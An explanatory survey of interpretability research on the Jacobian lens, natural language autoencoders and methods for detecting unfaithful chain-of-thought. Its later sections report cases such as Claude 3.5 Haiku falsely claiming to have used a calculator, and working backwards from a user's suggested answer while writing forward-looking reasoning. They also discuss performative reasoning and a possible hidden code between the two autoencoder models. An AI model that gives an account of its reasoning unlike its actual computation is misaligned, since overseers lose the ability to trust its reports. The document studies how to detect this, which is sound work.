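In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that turn a single activation vector into text without building an attribution graph. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) gives a ranked list of words, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes several short paragraphs. Both describe what a model represents at one point in the text but don't show how the model computed that representation.

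### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

An older method, the logit lens, treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. Let h be the residual stream at some layer and W the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final vector into logits. Then

logit lens(h) = W · norm(h)

where norm is the model's final normalisation. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. In late layers this works well. In earlier ones it often gives nonsense, because the directions that stand for concepts change from layer to layer and W fits only the final ones.

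Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a Jacobian (a table of derivatives). They measure how a small change in the residual stream at layer *l* and position *t* affects the final-layer residual stream at the same position and every later one, *t′*, and take the average:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

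To read an activation hₗ, they multiply it by this matrix and continue as with the logit lens:

J-lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗ hₗ))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the highest-scoring tokens form the readout. If Jₗ were the identity matrix, this method would be the same as the logit lens.

The average covers 1,000 passages of general text because a Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both what a concept means and how the model uses it in that prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direction represents spiders. On a question about legs, pushing along it raises the logit of "eight" by 3 and that of "spider" by 0.5. On nine other prompts, it raises "spider" by 0.5 and doesn't affect "eight". Based on the first prompt alone, the direction would be labeled "eight", but averaged over all ten, pushing along it raises "spider" by 0.5 and "eight" by only 0.3, so the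 label becomes "spider".

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt *FACT: the animal that spins webs has*. The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

A third method, the tuned lens, trains a map for each layer to predict the model's final output, and it tends to show the answer too early. On a question with the answer "red" and the unstated step "Mars", the tuned lens showed "red" at nearly every layer that Gurnee and colleagues could read, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". On six sets of prompts with a known unstated step, the J-lens found the step more reliably than the tuned lens or the logit lens, though its lead over the logit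 lens was small on two sets. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, but the researchers count this in its favour because they want to see intermediate steps, not early guesses at the output.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* did not reproduce the advantage. The J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Gurnee and colleagues would expect the J-lens to score poorly at predicting answers, but the post reports that it also lost on a task that the theory behind it predicts it should win. Averaging over 150 passages instead of 30 gave nearly the same result. Too little data is probably not the reason, because as few as ten passages were enough for the J-lens to beat the other lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models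 have the structure that the J-lens reads.

### The J-space

The J-lens assigns one vector to every token in the vocabulary. That is more vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so one could build almost any activation out of them in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time:

h = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ + remainder, with every wᵢ ≥ 0

Here each vᵢ is a J-lens vector and *k* is usually no more than 25. The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a sum can produce exactly. The researchers chose 25 because adding more J-lens vectors typically improved the match no more than adding random directions did.

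The J-space part of an activation is small. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain. Most of what the model represents, including much of its information about grammar, lies in the rest of the activation.

A word in the readout may just be part of how the model represents a broader topic, so 25 active words can't be counted as 25 separate ideas. When the model had read only "shark" in a list, the readout already contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine". With lists of 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

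### Swapping an unstated step

The claim that matters most for explaining answers is that the model computes with these words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes *The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is* with 8, and "spider" appears in the J-lens readout although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activation lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", and exchanged the two amounts. If V holds the two vectors and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the amounts are c = V⁺h and the new activation is

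h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

For example, if c is (5, 1), it becomes (1, 5), and the rest of h stays the same. After the swap, the model answered 6.

They repeated this on 50 two-step questions. The answer that fitted the new step became the model's top choice on 54% of them in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a rhyming couplet, swapping a planned "fight" for "light" changed the end of the line from "coming fight" to "morning light". So the planned word also affected the word before it, as in the earlier rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

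Swaps of the unstated step took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swaps of the answers, which suggests that the model uses the step before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against another explanation, that the "spider" vector contains a little of "8" and so the swap changes the answer directly.

The researchers tested whether the J-space has a special role or whether any representation of "spider" would work. They built a vector for each unstated step without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the step in different ways. They then split this vector into its J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder, and swapped each part on 90 questions.

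| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the independent vector | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The small J-space part did as well as the J-lens vectors. The remainder had some effect, but that effect nearly vanished when the researchers prevented later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space. This is the best evidence that the J-lens finds something the model uses, because the lens's definition doesn't guarantee this result.

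The model can also use the same vector in different computations. Swapping the "France" vector for the "China" vector changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling their strength raised this to 101. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors.

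### What the model can do without the J-space

Sonnet 4.5 uses some information without going through the J-space. The researchers gave it eight passages and, in the J-space, replaced the language of each with another, such as Spanish with French. When asked which language a Spanish passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

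In a similar test, the model had to continue text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

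Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more broadly. At every token, over a range of layers, they removed the activation's component along each of the ten strongest J-lens vectors. They left out the vectors for words the model was already likely to output, to avoid simply blocking the answer. With the heaviest suppression, accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero. Scores on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

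Under this treatment, the model's performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. The researchers think writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them in the J-space. They can't yet predict which tasks need the J-space. Their division into flexible and automatic tasks fits the examples, but they partly define an automatic task as one the model can still do under this treatment.

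### What the word lists leave out

The line-width test shows a basic limit of the J-lens, which is that a model can use information that never appears in the readout. The J-lens is also limited by its vocabulary. Each vector belongs to a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black", and "prompt injection" appears as two words that the reader has to put together. The readout also has no grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all be present without any sign of how they relate.

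Readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. These layers may not yet hold anything the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian may be a poor approximation so far from the output. In the last few layers, the readout becomes the next token. In the layers between, the researchers can't make sense of some readouts, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

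To get around the J-lens's single-token limit, researchers built vectors for about 12,700 common words from the model's activations just before it would say each one. Swapping the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which the J-lens can't do with the first token of each name. But like the tuned lens, these vectors sometimes show the answer too early.

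### The comparison with a workspace in the brain

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that most of the brain's processing happens in separate specialised systems, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that many of these systems can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space plays a similar functional role in a language model. They take no position on whether this involves subjective experience, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that the experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences or feel things in the way humans do.

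Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the work a landmark and accept most of the parallels, including the limited capacity and the use of one representation for many tasks. But they note that the brain's workspace keeps itself active through loops, whereas a transformer runs straight through its layers on each forward pass. They also expect the brain to have dedicated workspace neurons, while the J-space shares its units with everything else in the residual stream.

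Their most useful contribution was to propose tests, some of which Anthropic ran before the paper was final. In the brain, a stimulus tends to enter the workspace completely or not at all. To test for a similar effect, the researchers fed Claude a blend of the vectors for two country names. In early layers the activation reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model it settled near one country or the other. The jump also appeared in a measurement that didn't use the J-lens.

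In another test, a passage hinted at France with croissants and the Louvre, and the model was told to name either France or a different country. Removing the "France" vector from early J-space layers barely affected how well the model named France when told to, but it made the model say "France" about five times as often when told to name a different country. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the prefrontal cortex holds back an automatic response.

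A reader can accept the experimental results without accepting the comparison to the brain. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, writes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that he believes models have a "cognitive space", a working memory for intermediate variables within a forward pass, and that the J-lens can read it. He expects the lens to be useful, for example for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour, but limited. According to Anthropic, he also reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model.

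A more hostile essay, *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, attacks the choice to start from representations that the model can put into words. It calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness" and argues that none of the paper's controls address the problem. The objection has some force for the experiments on verbal report, because a method that selects vectors for their effect on future words will naturally find vectors that affect what the model reports, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. It is weaker against the two-step questions, where exchanging "spider" and "ant" made the model answer with a number that neither vector names.

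### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A J-lens readout is a list of single words, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can write sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have carried much of the information in the activation, in some form.

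The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's embedding with the activation. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a small trained map turns its last state into a vector.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never encountered an activation from a middle layer in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with an easier task. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Training then repeats these steps:

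1. The verbaliser reads an activation h and writes several descriptions.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector ĥ.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions with a small error ‖h − ĥ‖². A further penalty helps to keep the text readable.
4. Ordinary supervised training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

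FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The preparatory stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100s. The verbaliser then writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer once the researchers have computed the average.

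### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions have anything to do with the model's behaviour by editing one. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the carrot line from the original rhyme experiment. At the line break, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, Δ, gave them a direction to add to the model's activation at that token:

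h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. One edited couplet ended *His hunger was like a ferocious mouse*.

When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, but the steering succeeded only about half the time. Some lines were garbled, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same method worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The NLA for Opus may have been applied to a layer where the plan was less important, or the plan may be spread over several tokens.

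The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the edit might just have made the model more likely to say it. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. The edit named no odd number, but it made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The model's original tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

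### False details in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain clearly false claims about the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. To study these confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details such as names and quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text's subject.

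Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes and give little weight to a detail that appears once. They also deleted claims one at a time and ran the reconstructor again. Removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true.

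These checks cover only a description's claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading the text. Claims that the model was "considering" a rhyme or suspected a trick can't be verified this way, and their error rate could be higher or lower.

An activation oracle is related to the NLA, but its training is supervised. Researchers train a model to answer questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in, using examples with known answers. They can then ask directly about what interests them, but the oracle may guess from the question instead of reading the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by about ten percentage points. One oracle, when asked why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, gave a made-up and unrelated story about a memorable brand name. An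 NLA gets no question, so if it mentions Russian during an English conversation, that is somewhat better evidence that the activation contains something about Russian.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Training an NLA compares the original activation with the reconstructed one, but doesn't check whether the text in between is true. Suppose the verbaliser mentions a certain Korean king whenever an activation represents Korean court history. The reconstructor can learn to treat his name as a sign of that subject and rebuild the activation well. The verbaliser would then earn a high reward for saying that the passage mentions the king, even when it doesn't. This may be roughly what happens, because the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training while the variance explained roughly doubled.

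A description can also be accurate and still reveal little about the model's processing. The reconstructor begins as a copy of the model's early and middle layers, so if the verbaliser copied out the prompt, the reconstructor could recompute much of the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some copying, which they limit by keeping descriptions under 500 tokens and training on longer contexts. Even at an FVE of 0.8, the reconstruction misses a fifth of the variance, which could include the detail an investigator needs.

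The two models might develop a private code that hides meaning in the choice or order of words. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But a good paraphrase also preserves false claims, so this test can't detect confabulation.

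Gurnee and colleagues tried to reduce the risk by training the reconstructor first and then freezing it. Another model proposes short phrases, the reconstructor turns each into a vector, and a weighted sum of these vectors has to match the activation. Because the reconstructor is frozen, it can't adapt to anything the other model invents. In the blackmail scenario, where the J-lens showed only "black", this method produced "expose his affair and". But the match is less complete, with about 31% of the variance explained on a somewhat different measure.

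Checks from outside the training loop are more informative. On five kinds of prompt where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, NLA descriptions became more useful during training. The gain was sometimes small, and on one classification task the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. The descriptions also mostly agreed with features from sparse autoencoders. In one audit case, an attribution graph supported an NLA description suggesting that the model had worked out a sum before a tool returned a wrong result. Researchers can't directly observe some of what the descriptions claim, such as whether the model suspects a test, but they can at least change the prompt and see whether the descriptions change as expected.

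Researchers can also test an NLA by planting a concept and checking whether the NLA identifies it. In a forum comment, Viswanath describes splitting concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder, and injecting them into a model. When only the remainder was present, the model never named the concept, but the NLA named it almost every time. If this holds up, NLAs can detect content that the J-lens would miss and that the model itself can't report. Viswanath was replying to Nanda, who had written that he wasn't confident enough in NLAs to treat their output as ground truth in the case studies. The result only partly addresses that concern, because a single injected concept is probably much easier to identify than the contents of an activation on ordinary text.

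## Does the written reasoning match the computation inside?

A chain of thought consists of ordinary tokens, so researchers can draw an attribution graph for any of them and compare the computation with the written explanation. Lindsey and colleagues did this for three short maths answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Three maths problems

In the first problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph for this step showed the model working out the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied.

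The other two problems required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't calculate directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the number was probably a guess, though graphs can miss things. The guess may also have had some basis, since the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1, and the model could have learned to favour certain digits.

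In the last problem, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 fed into a feature for "4 / 5 → 0.8". The model had worked backwards from the user's answer, but in its text it gave the cosine first and then multiplied by 5 to get 4. If the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.76, so someone checking this step might have accepted 0.8 as a rounded value.

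Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers also changed the answer that the user suggested, the reasoning in the cosine problem consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, the model always found 8 as the root of 64, despite some second-guessing. This test shows, without a graph, that the user's suggestion controlled the cosine answer but not the square root answer. The graph also shows where the suggestion entered the reasoning and what the model did with it.

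Lindsey and colleagues call the examples somewhat artificial, and they had a clear idea of what they would find. The graph also can't show why the model used the suggestion at all, because circuit tracing holds attention fixed. The researchers propose looking for internal signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts, which could be used to detect it automatically.

### Comparing each sentence with its circuit

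Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built such a detector for Llama 3.1 8B. Tracing every token of a long chain takes too much memory, so their system, CIE-Scorer, traces only a few tokens per sentence:

1. Discard the tokens that the model was most certain about. Replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model finish the sentence again, and keep the tokens whose replacement makes the most difference to the meaning and to what the model predicts next.
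2. Build one small attribution graph for the sentence, tracing back from the last of these tokens.
3. Turn the graph into a vector with a neural network. This vector is the "internal" version of the sentence.
4. Average the model's layer-15 activations over all the tokens in the sentence. This is the "external" version.
5. Link the internal versions of all the sentences into one graph and the external versions into another, then measure the distance between the two graphs.

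The distance combines how much the matched sentences differ with how much the links between sentences differ. A large total counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

The researchers trained and tested the system on *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of chains that experts labelled faithful or unfaithful. The table gives the percentage of chains each method classified correctly. The last column gives the results of a corruption test.

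| Subject of the questions | CIE-Scorer | Language model as judge | Adding a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (LogiQA) | 69.0 | 52.9 | 57.5 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 78.0 | 61.1 | 51.1 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 77.0 | 73.7 | 71.6 |
| Biology (HLE-Bio) | 78.0 | 70.2 | 46.4 |

CIE-Scorer came first in every subject, though its lead over the judge in algebra was small. It also used about half as much memory as an earlier circuit-based method, which ran out of memory on the logic and biology questions.

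It is less clear that the score measures a mismatch between text and computation. The "external" version comes from the model's own activations, so the system compares two internal descriptions of the same sentence. Training also adjusts the distance to fit the labels, making it small for faithful chains and large for unfaithful ones, so it is really the output of a trained classifier. If the distance captured a general mismatch, a detector trained on one subject should work on others. This held for some pairs of subjects, but transfer to or from algebra mostly gave less than half the F1 score of a detector trained on the target subject. (F1 combines the share of unfaithful chains that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

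### Does the answer depend on the written tokens?

A different approach avoids labels altogether by intervening on the model. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, run a model on a question once with a chain of thought and once without. At one layer, they overwrite the activations at the chain's tokens with activations from the run without a chain. They then measure how much the log-probability of a reference answer falls. As a control, they do the same to an equal number of random tokens outside the chain. The result is the CoT Mediation Index:

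CMI = max(0, chain drop − control drop) / (chain drop + control drop)

If overwriting the chain lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2 (invented numbers), the index is (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. The researchers set the index to 0 when both drops are tiny, because the ratio would then be mostly noise.

They tested 11 models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require unstated intermediate steps, and plotted results for 20 prompts per model. These are seven of the models:

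| Model | CMI, averaged over layers | Average share of layers with an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 13% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.014 | 2% |
| Phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0% |

In most models, the effect was limited to a few layers, and it didn't grow with model size. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored far higher than Phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, perhaps because developers trained the smaller model specifically to reason. On TruthfulQA, the index was close to zero almost everywhere. On school maths problems, it tended to be higher for those that needed longer calculations.

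Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low score need not mean that the model bypassed its written reasoning. Attention can copy information out of the chain in an early layer, after which the model no longer needs the activations at the chain's tokens and overwriting them does nothing. Averaging over layers makes the problem worse, because a model that reads its chain thoroughly in only three of 32 layers will still get a low score. The ranking is another reason for caution, since DialoGPT-large, a chatbot model from 2019, scores well above Qwen3-8B but seems unlikely to make better use of written reasoning.

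### Concepts that the chain shares with a direct answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compare concepts instead of token positions. They have a model answer a question directly, then again after writing out its reasoning. In both cases, they use the same sparse autoencoder to list the features active at the position where the model gives its answer. Features in both lists are the shared concepts.

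They measure the overlap in several ways, including the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations. They also remove the shared concepts from the direct run and see how much less likely the answer becomes:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared concepts)

The overlap measures and Δp were only weakly related. For Llama 3.1 8B on logic questions, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, but removing the shared concepts lowered the answer's probability by only 0.145 on average. Across five models and four datasets, 54% of the examples with above-median similarity also had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Two runs can therefore activate nearly the same concepts even when those concepts have little influence on the answer.

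As a control, the researchers removed randomly chosen features that were active only in the direct run:

| Task | Qwen3-8B, shared | Qwen3-8B, control | Llama 3.1 8B, shared | Llama 3.1 8B, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science (ARC-Easy) | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Science facts (OpenbookQA) | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

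The control is not a fair comparison for some models. On logic questions, Llama had about 18 active features in the direct run and 13 of them were shared, so only four or five other features were available to remove in the control. The evidence for Qwen3-8B is stronger because the researchers also tested keeping only the shared concepts and deleting everything else. This fully restored the answer's probability on logic questions, while keeping an equal number of random active features restored only 8%.

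Wang and colleagues interpret a high Δp as a sign of faithful reasoning. But they include only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain. On these questions, the model may have computed the answer before writing the chain, so that the chain only justifies it. Δp would then be high because the same concepts would support the answer in both runs. The pattern across tasks fits this concern. Δp is highest for easy science questions, where Lanham and colleagues found that cutting or corrupting the chain hardly mattered, and lowest for maths, where written steps usually matter most. The maths scores may also be low simply because a probability that starts low can't fall far.

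On an exam question about Chinese folk art, the shared concepts in Gemma 2 9B included Chinese names written in Latin letters and exam text translated from Chinese. Some influential concepts matched the model's written reasoning, and others didn't appear in it. These omissions aren't necessarily a fault, because a good explanation of the answer needn't mention that the question seems to be translated.

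### Following a chain through the J-space

The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say, is another way to compare faithful and unfaithful chains. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use it in a detector called VERITAS. They take questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful chain and divide each chain into five equal parts. For every layer and part, they average the difference between the activations on the two kinds of chain. They use the words whose J-lens vectors are closest in direction to this difference as "anchors".

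VERITAS measures how closely the activations for a new chain match the anchors. It records where in the model and the chain the match is strong, which anchors match best, and whether the match changes in a consistent direction. A simple linear classifier combines these measurements. The scores below use activations from Qwen3-4B. They are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing gives 0.5. BonaFide is a second benchmark, made from hint tests.

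| Dataset | VERITAS | Better of two simple probes | Small language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Biology (HLE-Bio) | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

VERITAS did best on every dataset. It also transferred much better than CIE-Scorer, keeping 88–90% of its usual accuracy when the researchers trained it on one *FaithCoT-Bench* subject and applied it unchanged to another.

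However, VERITAS records the activations of Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B as that model reads a finished chain, so it doesn't examine the computation that produced the chain. The chains in *FaithCoT-Bench* come from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3-4B wrote none of them, yet on these four datasets it gave a slightly higher average score than Llama, which wrote some of them (0.72 against 0.70). If the detector relied on traces of the original computation, Llama would probably have an advantage.

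More likely, VERITAS detects something in the text that any competent model would pick up. The anchors are consistent with this. On BonaFide, faithful chains matched words such as "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess" more closely. On FaithCoT-Bench, the anchors for faithful chains related more to context and checking, while those for unfaithful chains related more to explaining and reporting. A tool that recognises poorly supported reasoning from its style could be useful, but it can't show that the text differs from what happened inside the model that wrote it.

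### When the answer settles before the text ends

The next two studies examine when a model's answer becomes fixed during its own reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stop DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at many points in a chain of thought and try to predict the final answer in three ways. They use a probe on the activations so far, a prompt that makes the model answer immediately, and a separate language model that identifies from the text which option, if any, the reasoning model has chosen.

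On MMLU exam questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the beginning, long before the reader was. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved more gradually. The researchers compared how quickly the accuracy of the probe and of the reader rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between these rates was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

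Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model settles on its answer early. In one chain of thought, the probe's confidence in one answer about the meaning of "New World Order" was above 90% before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

But text written after a probe's early prediction can still affect the answer. In another question, the model had to work out what a line of code prints in Python 3. After the model had gone through the options, the probe predicted, with 90% confidence, an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, the model noted the difference between the versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed too. A model may often have a strong first guess and then check it. When the check confirms the guess, the text looks unnecessary,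 although it could have exposed a mistake.

Expressions of doubt give some evidence that models do check their work. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations appeared in 2.0% of the steps in these chains, compared with 4.5% in the others. According to the paper's abstract, these occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but the figures support only a weaker claim. The written doubt also did not consistently come before or after the change in the probe's prediction.

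Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, look for the sentence at which the answer settles. They force an answer after each sentence and record the model's confidence pᵢ. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase,

i* = the sentence *i* with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

They leave out questions that the model answers correctly without reasoning, so at least some of the text should matter. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually settled in a single step. This step came 43–68% of the way through the chain, depending on the dataset. In a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, it came only 13–23% of the way through. Its position depended more on the model than on the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise question difficulty.

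After the boundary, the models often rechecked their work or expressed doubt, but their confidence in the answer stayed high. To test whether this later text mattered, the researchers took GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition maths problems and either changed some of the numbers before the boundary and removed the text after it, or changed some of the numbers after the boundary.

| Numbers changed | Answer survives, changes before the boundary | Answer survives, changes after it |
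|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but corrupting half the numbers in the later text still changed 28% of the answers, so the model was still using it. Errors in the later text can change the answer even though removing that text doesn't, as one would expect if it works as a check. Scalena and colleagues also warn against calling the later text useless, since it might adjust the model's confidence or help with a follow-up question. Their method measures only which answer the model gives when forced to stop.

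In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), probes could predict GPT-OSS 20B's final choice of action on two tool-use benchmarks before the model began reasoning. Their accuracy fell early in the chain of thought, then recovered. The choice may have become unsettled for a while, or the probes may work less well on that part of the text.

### What the labels measure

CIE-Scorer and VERITAS learn from labels, and their reported accuracy measures agreement with those labels. Nobody has a complete record of how a large model reached an answer, so the labels must be based on something else.

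For *FaithCoT-Bench*, expert annotators read more than 1,000 chains and marked over 300 as unfaithful. They chose between two main causes. In post-hoc reasoning, the text justifies an answer that the model appears to have chosen already. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps may each look sensible but don't properly connect the question to the answer. The annotators also looked for eight specific signs within these categories and marked the steps responsible. They agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97.

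Close agreement shows that annotators applied the criteria in the same way, but not that they identified the model's actual computation. In the cosine problem, the text moved sensibly from 0.8 to 4. The user's suggestion might have made an annotator suspicious, but the steps don't show that the model had divided 4 by 5. If the annotator had marked the chain as faithful, a detector that correctly found the backward reasoning would have been scored as wrong. A detector that agreed perfectly with such labels would reproduce the annotators' mistakes. Wang and colleagues, in their study of shared concepts, doubt that people can make these judgements reliably.

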